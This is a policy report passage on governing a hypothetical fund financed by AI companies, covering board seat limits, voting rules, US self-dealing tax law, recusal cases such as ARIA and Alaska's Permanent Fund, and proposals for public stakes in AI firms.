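A cap on company seats does little to limit the companies' control if they also choose the independent directors. The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks have long had a version of this problem. They are part of the US central bank and supervise many of the commercial banks that own their stock. *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how each Reserve Bank's nine directors are chosen. The stockholding banks elect three Class A directors to represent themselves and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appoints three Class C directors, who also represent the public. The stockholding banks therefore elect six of the nine directors, including half of those who represent the public.

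The Reserve Banks had a lot of influence over these elections, since they typically found and vetted the candidates. Turnout among the member banks was often low. In 2010, 82 of the 108 directors were the president or chief executive of their company.

During the financial crisis, the Reserve Banks made more than a trillion dollars of emergency loans. GAO identified at least 18 current or former directors, from nine of the 12 Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that used the emergency programmes. Fifteen of them were Class A directors. GAO found no evidence that the boards had helped approve borrowers or set terms, or that the programmes had systematically favoured particular institutions. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, stressed in his reply that directors' firms had received no special treatment, according to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*.

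The findings about the votes are reassuring, but some directors also spoke to staff as company executives. For example, the New York Fed consulted General Electric, whose chief executive was a Class B director, while designing a programme to support the market for short-term corporate debt. Officials said they would have consulted the company anyway because it was one of the largest borrowers in that market. That is probably true, but it makes this kind of influence hard to avoid. The invented fund would likewise have to ask Company A about its models whether or not the company had a seat. The New York Fed later began recording contacts involving directors in memos to the chair of its audit committee, and a fund could do the same.

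The crisis also exposed weaknesses in the definition of independence. Class B directors can't be officers or employees of a bank, but the head of Lehman Brothers held a Class B seat, presumably because Lehman was an investment bank and fell outside the rule. Goldman Sachs was also an investment bank until September 2008, when it became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve. That change immediately made the New York Fed's chairman ineligible to serve, because he was a Class C director who also sat on Goldman's board and owned its stock. The New York Fed requested a waiver without consulting its full board. While the request was pending, the chairman acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan that the New York Fed didn't know about. The waiver came through in January 2009, and the chairman resigned that May.

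An independent director of the invented fund could lose independence just as suddenly if a contributing company bought the director's employer. The fund's rules should suspend the director's vote automatically until the conflict ends, because a board in a crisis will usually have a good excuse to delay the suspension.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, took away Class A directors' vote on who becomes a Reserve Bank's president, who oversees the staff who supervise the banks. Directors elected by the banks used to hold six of the nine votes. They now hold three of six, because the banks still elect the Class B directors. The Federal Reserve Board must still approve the choice. The New York Fed went further by limiting Class A directors' places on two important committees and excluding them from the appointment of senior supervision staff. These limits give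 bankers less say over who supervises them while still letting them share what they know about their district's economy.

### Two accountants out of five

The US audit regulator limits how many of its board seats accountants can hold. Congress created the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* requires that exactly two of the board's five members be current or former certified public accountants, which guarantees some expertise while keeping accountants in a minority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chooses the members and approves the board's budget. An accountant can chair the board only after five years out of practice, according to the SEC's *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process* (2025).

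Counting professional licences is simple, but it isn't a very good measure of interests. The limit would count an accountant who had spent twenty years exposing bad audits, but not a lawyer who had spent as long defending audit firms. An AI fund would have the same problem if it limited the number of computer scientists on its board. It would do better to limit the number of members with recent pay, shares or research money from a contributing company.

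The limit is still in force. *SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members* (Ervine, 2026) reported in August that the SEC was looking for someone who had never been a certified public accountant to fill a seat until October 2031. The current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*).

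But the limit hasn't protected the board from the body that appoints it. The SEC removed four of the five members and sharply cut board members' pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). The members' staggered five-year terms would normally prevent such a sudden change. The SEC's chairman had earlier complained that the board's budget was growing much faster than the SEC's own, and a government may have legitimate reasons to change a regulator's direction. But a contributing company with the same powers over a fund could replace all the other board members while staying within a strict cap on its own seats.

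### Two majorities at the Global Fund

The Global Fund protects recipients from donors by requiring both groups to agree. Its bylaws, last amended in May 2022, divide the 20 voting board members into two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). One group has eight donor representatives, one private company representative and one private foundation representative. The other has seven representatives from developing countries, two from non-governmental organisations and one from communities affected by the diseases the fund fights. If the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each group.

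With everyone present, that means seven votes out of ten in each group, so four members of either group can block a decision, but one donor can't do so alone. In February, the board adopted a decision on $260 million of special investments. Unnamed sources cited by Djoko Kamgain (2026) in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* said that the United States, historically the largest donor, did not support it.

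The rule's best-known failure came in 2006, when the board was choosing an executive director. Rivers's *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director* describes a contest between Michel Kazatchkine, a French ambassador, and Michel Sidibé, a Malian official at the United Nations' AIDS programme. Kazatchkine had the support of nearly all the donor group and about half the recipient group, while Sidibé had nearly all the recipient group and about half the donor group. The Global Fund (2006) confirmed that candidates had won two-thirds of the whole board but not two-thirds of each group. It had to start a new search, and Kazatchkine got the job in February 2007.

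Rivers, in *The Executive Director Selection*, defended the rule because it had blocked a decision only twice in five years and had forced the board to look for someone both groups could accept. That record is encouraging, though members may have dropped proposals they knew would fail. Aidspan, the watchdog organisation Rivers ran, later reported another deadlock under the same rule, over electing a board chair. Donors could also still use their funding as leverage, even though recipients had an equal vote. Rivers wrote that some European donors had hinted heavily in 2006 that their future support depended on whether their preferred candidate won.

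Rivers suggested that if no candidate met the usual threshold, the board could use a fallback, such as five votes in each group or 14 of all 20. Based on the numbers Rivers reported, both leading candidates would probably have passed either test, so the board would still have needed a way to choose between them. The Global Fund now uses straw polls and several rounds of voting to identify the most preferred candidate before a final vote at the normal thresholds. In October the Global Fund (2026) announced that its board had appointed Mark Dybul as the next executive director.

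Copying the whole rule would be a mistake for the invented fund. If the three company directors formed their own group, two-thirds of the group would be two votes, so any two of them could block anything the other nine directors wanted. Separate majorities can also seem too complicated to keep. The founding framework of GCERF, a Geneva fund that works against violent extremism, called for majorities in two groups, but its staff proposed to start with a simple majority of all voting members present because it was simpler (*Governance Documents Part 1*, 2015).

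### Matching the voting rule to the decision

The invented fund could approve ordinary grants by a simple majority of the full board. Six of the eight independent directors could then approve a grant even if all the companies opposed it. The companies could still block a grant if three independent directors joined them, but with a higher threshold they would need fewer.

The fund's rules need more protection from change, because the companies could use a temporary majority to weaken every other safeguard. The fund could require six votes out of 11 to change a rule, including votes from at least five of the eight independent directors.

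| Rule for changing the fund's rules | Independent allies the companies need to pass a change | Independent allies they need to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Eight of 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Six of 11, including five independent directors | 5 | 3 |

The separate majority is as effective as an eight-vote threshold at stopping the companies from changing the rules, and it doesn't make blocking any easier for them. Unlike the Global Fund's rule, it gives a veto only to the independent directors. It would still fail if the companies had gained control of the appointment process and filled five independent seats with allies.

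Company directors should have no vote on some matters. These include choosing the chief executive, the auditor and new independent directors, deciding how to vote the fund's shares in the companies, deciding whether to sue a company that misses a promised payment, and awarding grants to test a contributing company's models. An independent lawyer could settle disputes about whether a grant falls into that last category. A fixed list avoids arguments about the most predictable conflicts, which the board would otherwise have to handle one at a time through recusal, in which a director withdraws from a decision because of a personal or company interest.

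Removing the company directors leaves eight voters, who would tie 27% of the time if each voted at random. A tie would defeat the proposal, so four sympathetic independent directors could stop a test without help from the company directors. Giving an independent chair a second vote in a tie would fix this, as would adding a ninth independent director.

The fund also needs a rule for what happens when the board can't agree. The Global Fund sometimes approves motions without a vote unless enough members object. Four objections from either group normally stop a motion, but stopping one that refuses funding takes four from each group. For the invented fund, the more dangerous deadlock would be over the yearly budget. If a failed vote meant no budget, the companies and three allies could halt $2 billion of grants. The fund could prevent this by carrying the previous year's budget forward until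 the board agreed on a new one.

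## Bans on self-dealing

Limiting the contributing companies' votes stops them from approving a contract by themselves, but it doesn't stop a contract that the independent directors also want. The directors may have good reasons, because a company that already works with the fund could offer the lowest price. The fund can ban such contracts, check that each one is fair, or keep people with a stake in the contract out of the decision.

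A *flat ban* forbids a deal with an insider even when the fund would gain from it. A *fairness review* allows the deal if people with no stake in it find that the fund gets at least as much as it gives. *Recusal* changes only who decides, so the remaining directors can approve any terms their fiduciary duty allows. A flat ban makes the fund miss some good deals, but it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a fair price or on directors' willingness to disappoint a colleague.

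### Why US law moved to a flat ban

The US first tried a form of fairness review for private foundations. Under a 1950 law, a foundation could lend money to its founder or buy the founder's property if the terms were roughly what strangers would have agreed to. The main penalty for an unfair deal was the loss of the foundation's tax exemption, which punished the charity and could leave the founder with the gains.

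In 1965 the US Treasury told Congress that most foundations behaved well, but that some donors borrowed from their foundations, rented property to them or sold them assets. It was hard to check whether these deals were fair, because officials had to work out the proper price of each one, sometimes years later and for property with no ready market. A donor could also gain from a deal at a fair price. For example, a business owner whom the banks had turned away would benefit greatly from a foundation loan at the normal interest rate.

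The Treasury recommended forbidding most dealings between a foundation and its insiders, and Congress largely followed this advice in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The act created section 4941 of the tax code, which technically taxes these dealings instead of outlawing them.

### Who counts as an insider

The tax code calls an insider a *disqualified person*. Tax Notes' *Sec. 4946 Definitions and special rules* lists a foundation's substantial contributors, its managers, and anyone who owns more than 20% of the voting power of a company that is a substantial contributor. A donor generally becomes a substantial contributor by giving more than $5,000, if that is also more than 2% of everything the foundation has received. The definition also covers these people's close families and any company in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of the votes.

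The legal definition would easily cover all three companies behind the invented fund. It would also cover the fund's 11 directors, including the independent ones, because directors count as managers. But it would not cover a senior engineer at Company A, unless the engineer also sat on the fund's board or held a very large stake in the company. It also would not cover a cloud provider that owned 15% of Company A and resold its models. A fund that copied the definition would therefore leave out some of the people and businesses closest to its donors.

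### What section 4941 forbids

The forbidden dealings and most of the exceptions below come from govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4941*. Treasury regulations supply the details in the last row.

| Type of dealing | Example from the invented fund | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, exchanging or leasing property | The fund rents an office from Company A | The company may buy back the fund's shares if every holder of that class gets the same terms, at fair market value or better |
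| Lending money | The fund lends Company A $50 million | The company may lend to the fund without interest for charitable purposes |
| Supplying goods, services or facilities | The fund buys computing power from Company A | The company may supply them free for charitable purposes |
| Paying an insider | The fund pays one of its directors | The fund may pay a reasonable amount for personal services it needs |
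| Using the fund's money or assets for an insider's benefit | The fund pays a donation that Company A had legally promised to a university | Incidental benefits, such as good publicity, don't count |

The exception for personal services covers work such as legal and investment advice, but in 1997 the US Tax Court refused to extend it to cleaning and maintenance. A company would therefore struggle to argue that a computing contract qualifies.

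The section applies to indirect dealings as well as direct ones, but it usually doesn't cover a grant that the grantee spends on access to the AI company's models, unless the fund controls the grantee or arranged the purchase.

### The two tiers of tax

The company or person who dealt with the foundation pays an initial tax of 10% of the *amount involved*, the value of whichever side of the exchange was worth more. They owe this for each year or part of a year until they correct the deal or the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, formally demands the tax. The IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* adds that a manager who knowingly took part pays 5%, unless they had a reasonable cause and did not act wilfully.

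If nobody corrects the deal in that time, the insider owes a further 200%. A manager who refused to agree to the correction owes 50%. Correcting a deal means undoing it as far as possible and leaving the foundation no worse off than if the insider had met the highest fiduciary standards.

These taxes fall on the people who made the deal, which fixes the main flaw in the 1950 law. But they deter the directors of a very large fund less, because the law caps the managers' tax at $20,000 per deal at each stage. On a $100 million contract, a 5% tax would be $5 million without the cap, so the cap removes more than 99% of the penalty. Congress doubled the first-tier rates and the caps in 2006, when it could not have anticipated AI companies' computing bills.

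### The looser rule for public charities

Public charities can do business with their insiders as long as the insiders don't get too good a deal. Congress added this rule, section 4958, in July 1996, according to Tax Notes. It applies to anyone who has had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. An insider who gets too good a deal owes a tax of 25% of the *excess benefit*, the amount the charity overpaid, as Tax Notes' *Sec. 4958 Taxes on excess benefit transactions* explains. An insider who doesn't return the excess in time owes a further 200% of it.

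A charity can protect a deal by following a set procedure. Directors without a conflict of interest must approve the deal in advance, compare it with similar deals elsewhere and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then presumes that the price was fair unless it can produce evidence otherwise. This works well for a chief executive's salary, because hundreds of similar organisations publish what they pay. Directors would find it harder to price six months of access to an unreleased AI model that only one company has.

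### Why a wholly owned LLC escapes both rules

Section 4941 applies to private foundations, and section 4958 applies to public charities and a few other tax-exempt organisations. An LLC owned by an ordinary company is none of these. US tax law normally treats such an LLC as part of its owner and so disregards payments between the two.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could therefore spend its money on access to Anthropic's own Claude models, at full price, without triggering either penalty tax. Anthropic could close this gap by writing the terms of section 4941 into the fund's governing agreement. It would also have to let someone outside the company enforce them, because the ban would give little protection if only Anthropic could enforce it.

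### Computing power at 30% below market price

Suppose Company A offers to sell the example fund a year of computing power for its grantees at $70 million. The market price is $100 million, so the fund would save $30 million. The fund would be a private foundation under US law.

The discount doesn't matter under section 4941. The amount involved is $100 million, because the computing is worth more than the money. Company A would therefore owe $10 million for the first year or part of a year. If the parties took 18 months to correct the deal, the company would owe at least $20 million. If they never corrected it, the company would owe another $200 million, or more if the market price had risen in the meantime.

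A fairness review would probably approve the offer, since the fund pays less than the computing is worth. Under a recusal rule, Company A's appointee would leave the room and the other ten directors would decide. They could approve this offer or a much worse one.

| Rule | Computing worth $100 million, sold for $70 million | The same computing, sold for $130 million | The same computing, free |
|---|---|---|---|
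| Flat ban, as in section 4941 | Forbidden, with a tax of $10 million a year and then $200 million | Forbidden, with a tax of $13 million a year and then $260 million | Allowed for charitable purposes |
| Fairness review, as in section 4958 | Allowed | Forbidden, with a tax of $7.5 million and then $60 million | Allowed |
| Recusal alone | Allowed if the other directors approve | Allowed if the other directors approve | Allowed if the other directors approve |

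The case for the flat ban depends on what happens after the first year. By then, grantees may have written their software for Company A's systems. Suppose the company raises its price to $110 million a year, while switching would cost $125 million that year, made up of $100 million for computing elsewhere and $25 million for the move. An honest reviewer who looks at one year at a time will approve the new price every year. By the end of the fifth year, the fund has paid $510 million for computing worth $500 million and has depended on a donor throughout.

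A recusal rule can still let companies trade votes. Company B's appointee has no direct interest in Company A's contract, so they can vote on it. If Company B plans to offer the fund a similar contract next year, its appointee may vote for Company A's contract and expect Company A's appointee to return the favour.

The law forbids a company from selling computing to a fund it donates to, even at a 30% discount, but allows it to give the fund computing for free, because then none of the fund's money reaches the company. The fund can still pay other people for costs such as insurance and maintenance, as long as it pays nothing to the company.

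The fund could also use the same exception to get around the problem. It could accept $30 million of free computing from Company A and buy the other $70 million from an unrelated supplier. It would still get $100 million of computing for $70 million, and Company A would get no revenue. If Company A refused, the fund would learn that the company's original offer had been at least partly commercial. The refusal wouldn't prove that the company had only wanted the sale, because the discounted price might have only just covered its costs.

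A complete ban would go too far for the invented fund, because some grantees need access to Company A's own models. The fund could ban buying anything from Company A that an unrelated supplier also sells, and review its other purchases from the company for fairness. For those other purchases, it could require the lowest price that Company A charges any customer and publish the contract.

### Dealings that an AI fund's ban should name

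*Free cloud credits and model access* are legal under US law but need conditions. Credits often expire, which pushes researchers to use one company's systems quickly and heavily. The terms of service may also restrict what researchers can test or publish. The fund should accept credits only if grantees can move their work elsewhere and publish their results without the company's permission.

*Hiring* mostly falls outside section 4941, because a company that offers a job to fund staff isn't taking anything from the fund. Staff should have to report job talks with a contributing company as soon as the talks start, hand over any work that involves the company, and observe a cooling-off period after they leave the fund.

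Early access to research results gives a company time to fix a dangerous fault before publication, but the company could also use that time to prepare its publicity, release a rival study or sell shares. The fund should give every affected company the same notice and only the information it needs for a fix. No company should have the right to edit or delay the report.

*Investments in a donor's suppliers and customers* can help the donor without any contract between it and the fund. If the fund put $200 million into a business that builds data centres for Company A, Company A could get them sooner or more cheaply. The builder wouldn't be a disqualified person unless insiders held more than 35% of its votes. The fund could refuse to invest directly in any business that gets more than, say, 10% of its revenue from contributing companies. The rule would need an exception for broad index funds,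 which hold small stakes in almost every large company.

*Grants to groups that lobby on the companies' side* are the hardest to define. The US taxes foundations' own lobbying, but foundations can generally still give unrestricted money to a charity that does some lobbying. A think tank that opposes AI regulation might sincerely believe what it writes and do useful research. Banning grants to any group that agrees with the companies would exclude a lot of honest people and push the fund towards the other side of the argument.

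### Benefits that no transaction rule covers

Research on corporate charity suggests that grants can help a donor politically even when the donor gets no money back. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, found that the foundations of large US companies gave more to charities in a congressional district after its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. Giving fell for a while after the representative left Congress.

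A district doesn't become needier when its representative changes committees, so the timing of the grants suggests a political motive. The companies' openly political donations followed a similar pattern. A charity was also more than four times as likely to receive a grant if a politician sat on its board. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That amount was more than twice what the companies' political action committees gave to candidates. The estimate relies on a simple model of how companies seek influence, so it is much less certain than the pattern in the grants.

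Their second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), is closer to the invented fund's situation. It examined public comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 on rules proposed by US federal agencies. It found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving a grant from that company's foundation. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When recent grantees had commented too, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer in wording to the company's comments.

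This doesn't show that the grants changed anybody's mind. A company may give to groups that already agree with it, and the money may pay for someone to write the comments. Either way, an official is likely to give a point more weight after reading it from both a company and an apparently independent charity. Section 4941 doesn't apply, because the company has sold nothing and the law treats general goodwill as an incidental benefit.

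The fund can reduce the problem by using its grant agreements to require each grantee to name the fund and its contributing companies in any comment it sends to a regulator about AI. Officials could then discount the comment as they saw fit. The fund should also let people with no connection to the companies choose which policy groups to support, since a grant that the companies cannot direct is much less useful to them.

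### Recusal at Gavi and ARIA

Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, has long let vaccine companies sit on its board but asked them to withdraw from decisions that affect them. It has reserved one seat for manufacturers from industrialised countries and another for those from developing countries. Members must declare their interests, and the board's minutes record when an industry representative withdraws and does not vote.

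The arrangement works partly because Gavi's board doesn't usually choose between suppliers. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, buys most of the vaccines that Gavi pays for. An industry member can withdraw from a decision on their employer's vaccine and still advise on questions such as how long a new factory takes to build. The arrangement is harder to apply to decisions that affect the whole market, because a member who withdrew from all of them would have very little left to do, and one who stayed would often be voting on the industry's income.

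At the invented fund, a grant to test Company A's model is an easy case. A $300 million programme on AI and wages is harder, because its findings could hurt all three companies about equally. Under an ordinary conflict policy, each appointee could say that the programme doesn't concern their employer in particular. This is a reason to prefer the fixed list of excluded matters in the rules on limited votes, and to add any programme whose results could affect regulation of the whole industry.

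Recusal can also help a company block a grant. If the fund still requires six votes after directors withdraw, each absence has the same effect as a vote against the grant. If all three company appointees withdraw, the threshold should fall to five, a majority of the eight remaining directors.

A director with a conflict of interest also has to withdraw early enough to avoid influencing the decision. Transparency International UK's *Late recusals* describes how the British government chose the head of its new football regulator in 2025. The culture secretary approved the preferred candidate in April and withdrew from the process almost a month later. The prime minister withdrew in June, after indicating that the appointment was acceptable. Both had influenced the choice before withdrawing. At a fund, the director should withdraw before receiving the papers and should not discuss the decision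 privately with staff.

Some conflicts of interest are too broad to manage through recusal. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public agency that pays for high-risk research, and in 2026 accepted a senior job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the British science minister, told a parliamentary committee that officials learned of the plan on 31 July. In August the department agreed that Clifford could keep both roles if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from the company.

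ARIA has a commercial licence with Anthropic, so the conflict was more than theoretical. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has alleged impropriety. Anthropic said Clifford was not involved in its commercial talks with ARIA and could not see them. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant for recusal to resolve.

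Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the job became public, and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. McDonald wrote that for those two months ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and that it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. In effect, the government had moved from recusal to a temporary flat ban on new deals, so nobody had to judge which discussions about AI might help Anthropic, though ARIA also gave up any partnership that would have been worth having.

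### Interests inside the UK's Sovereign AI fund

A publicly owned fund has no donor on its board, but the people who run it can still have private interests. The UK's Sovereign AI fund has £640 million of public money to invest in British AI start-ups. Its managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, joined in May 2026 after a decade in venture capital. According to Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, Ashman stands to profit from three companies that the fund has backed.

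Williamson relies on a conflict-of-interest statement that a government department attached to an email by mistake. The statement lists *carried interest*, a share of an investment fund's profits, in 17 funds that Ashman's former employers set up. Three of the funds hold stakes in CuspAI or Olix, two AI companies. Ashman also has a direct personal investment in a third company.

Official announcements confirm that the public fund invested in both named companies. Sovereign AI (2026) announced in July that it had joined CuspAI's $450 million funding round, and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced the investment in Olix in August. The announcements don't confirm Ashman's interests, and the evidence for those is the leaked statement.

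The fund had already published its position on conflicts when it appointed Ashman. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) says Ashman withdraws from decisions that could involve a real or perceived conflict, under terms agreed with the department's most senior official. The leaked interests are consistent with that and don't show that Ashman took part in either investment or broke any rule.

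But someone who withdraws from a decision can still benefit from it. Suppose a public investment helps raise the value of an older fund's stake by £50 million. If that fund's partners keep 20% of the profit and a former partner is due a tenth of their share, the former partner gains £1 million without having voted. The managing partner also chairs the committee that makes individual investments up to a set limit, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. When the chair withdraws, the people who remain may be deciding on something that affects their boss's finances.

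The published declaration named no companies, so outsiders could not compare Ashman's interests with the fund's investments. The British government was more open about the first chair of its AI Safety Institute, publishing the chair's outside jobs and directorships along with the safeguards it had agreed. If the Sovereign AI fund had done the same, and recorded each withdrawal next to the relevant investment, the leak would have revealed much less.

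A stricter rule could bar the fund from backing any company in which its managing partner has an interest, but the fund might then have to turn away some of the start-ups it exists to support. Experienced technology investors usually have some carried interest, which is often difficult to sell. The fund could instead require managers to give up any profit that arises after the public investment. That would remove most of the incentive for self-dealing, although accountants would have to agree on how much of a company's later growth to count.

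### The Alaska trustee and the meetings

A dispute at the Alaska Permanent Fund in 2024 involved introductions, which a ban on self-dealing doesn't cover. Ellie Rubenstein was vice-chair of the fund's board and ran a private equity firm. The Alaska Landmine's *Permanent Fund board member set up meetings between money managers* published leaked emails about meetings she had set up between the fund's staff and business associates. It also described a London meeting between one of the fund's analysts and her father, who co-founded Carlyle, an investment firm that already managed about $800 million for the fund.

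The fund's chief investment officer had told colleagues he was concerned about conflicts of interest. In one email, he wrote that Rubenstein had told him he or the head of private equity should be meeting her father, "not an analyst". The two sides disagree about who arranged the London meeting. According to Cole's *Permanent Fund trustee Rubenstein claims 'falsehoods' by APFC execs in emails*, a spokesman denied that Rubenstein had arranged it, and Carlyle said it had done so itself.

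Rubenstein resigned that July, citing the demands of running a firm and the controversy's effect on her health. *A CEO abruptly resigned from a board after leaked emails* (Halftermeyer, 2024) reported that the spokesman defended introducing investment managers as part of a board member's job and said the fund had not invested with anyone Rubenstein referred. Rubenstein said she had always followed policy.

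If that account is right, there was no transaction to ban and no vote to withdraw from. An introduction can still put pressure on staff, because they know that the board member who made it helps oversee them. But board members often have better contacts than the staff do, and a rule against all introductions would waste them.

The board responded by changing how it handled investment referrals and how its members communicated with staff, Halftermeyer reported. By December, the board papers of the corporation that manages the fund included an investment referral log and a disclosure report (APFC, *Board of Trustees Quarterly Meeting*, 2024). The governor also commissioned an outside law firm to recommend ways to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest. The firm found the staff and trustees dedicated to the fund's aims, according to the Alaska Governor's Office's *Alaska Permanent Fund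 Corporation Governance Study Released* (2025).

The hypothetical fund could keep a similar log for grants, suppliers and investments. A director who wanted to suggest a laboratory would write to the secretariat, which would remove the director's name before passing the proposal to reviewers. The fund would publish the results at the end of each year. If it had approved 12 of the 30 proposals suggested by directors (40%) and only 10% of the others, the reason might simply be that directors know better laboratories. The reviewers' scores would help to show whether that was true, because the reviewers would not have known who suggested each laboratory.

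## Funds that own shares in the AI companies

Recusal and referral logs deal with people who have an interest that their colleagues don't share. When a fund owns shares in its contributors, all of its directors have the same interest, because the grants budget depends on the shares' value. Recusal can't resolve this, because every director would have to withdraw.

### What a falling share price costs

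A 10% fall in the three companies' shares would cost the hypothetical fund $5 billion, or two and a half years of grants. Suppose a university asks for $20 million to test the companies' models, and the directors see a 5% chance that it will find a fault serious enough to cause such a fall. The fund's expected loss is $250 million, more than 12 times the grant. Even at a 0.4% chance, the expected loss would equal the grant.

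The companies benefit from this without holding a seat or a vote on the fund's board. They benefit even if the fund's own shares are non-voting, because those shares fall in value too. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, both have this exposure, and public pension plans have some of it. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest plans were likely to profit from the AI boom long before any national wealth fund existed.

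The calculation leaves out what happens if nobody runs the test. An undiscovered fault might have a 30% chance of causing an accident that halves the companies' value. That is an expected loss of 15%, or $7.5 billion, so a fund that planned to hold the shares for decades would do better to find the fault early and accept the 10% fall. Owning shares can therefore give a long-term fund a reason to look for problems through safety research.

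This isn't true of research on wages or competition. If Congress responds to a study of job losses by passing a tax that lowers the companies' value by 10%, the public gains the revenue but the fund loses $5 billion. Directors who think their fiduciary duty is to protect the endowment could persuade themselves to reject such a study.

There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the shares as insurance. If AI puts many people out of work, the companies will probably be worth a great deal, so a fund that supports displaced workers would have the most money when the most people needed it. This argument depends on the fund paying for harm that AI companies' success might cause, so it is much weaker for a fund that pays for tests of their models.

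### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI published its policy paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The passage on a Public Wealth Fund, which Gardels quotes, describes a fund that would hold diversified, long-term investments in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. If a tenth of such a fund were in AI companies, a 10% fall in their shares would reduce its assets by only 1%.

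The passage doesn't cover who would run the fund or vote its shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas early and exploratory. It offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models for work that builds on these ideas, so the company is also paying for some of the research on how such a fund should work. The title of Salvaggio (2026), *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, gives the harsher view that OpenAI's paper is partly advertising.

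The *Financial Times* reported a more concentrated proposal in July. Altman suggested that every leading US developer give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reported that talks had gone on for more than a year. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, an investor newsletter, reported no sign that the other developers had agreed.

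OpenAI offered the government a stake while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win favour. Altman said the aim was to give the public a share of the gains, and he may have had both motives.

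The government's financial interest would be small. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4.3 billion, compared with annual federal spending of around $7 trillion. The loss would matter more politically if the shares were held in accounts in individual citizens' names. Millions of people would see their balances fall after a regulator's decision, and some would complain to their representatives.

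### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the government to hold a voting stake ten times as large. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts to issue new shares to the government until it held half of each company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The government would get the same proportion of every class of share, so a founder couldn't keep control by giving it only shares with weak voting rights.

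Half the votes are enough to block an ordinary resolution, because a tie fails, but not to pass one if everyone else votes against it. Many shareholders never vote, so the government would usually win. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the votes as a way to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman and give people "the ability to stand up and say no," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

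#### The seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

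The conflict rules are stricter than those of most bodies in this report, though they have gaps.

| Subject | Rule in the bill | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Commissioners, spouses and dependants may have no financial interest in a covered AI company | Adult children and other relatives who aren't dependants |
| Earlier jobs | Nobody whom a covered company employed in the previous two years may join | Outside lawyers, consultants and grantees whom the company paid |
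| Company boards | Commissioners, spouses and dependants may not sit on a covered company's board | Close friends and business partners |
| Recusal | A commissioner withdraws from decisions that uniquely affect certain former employers, including those of close family | Decisions that affect a rival or the whole industry |
| Later jobs | No pay or board seat from a covered company for five years | Jobs at investors in those companies, or at smaller AI firms |
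| Publication | The commission publishes its votes every quarter, in machine-readable form | The reasons for each vote |

The five-year wait after service is long enough to deter most commissioners from voting with a future job in mind. But these rules don't cover the people the commission would choose to represent the fund on each company's board. The bill only requires those representatives to be "qualified". A company's vice-president could resign and become a representative days later, unless general federal ethics law or the commission's own rules prevented it.

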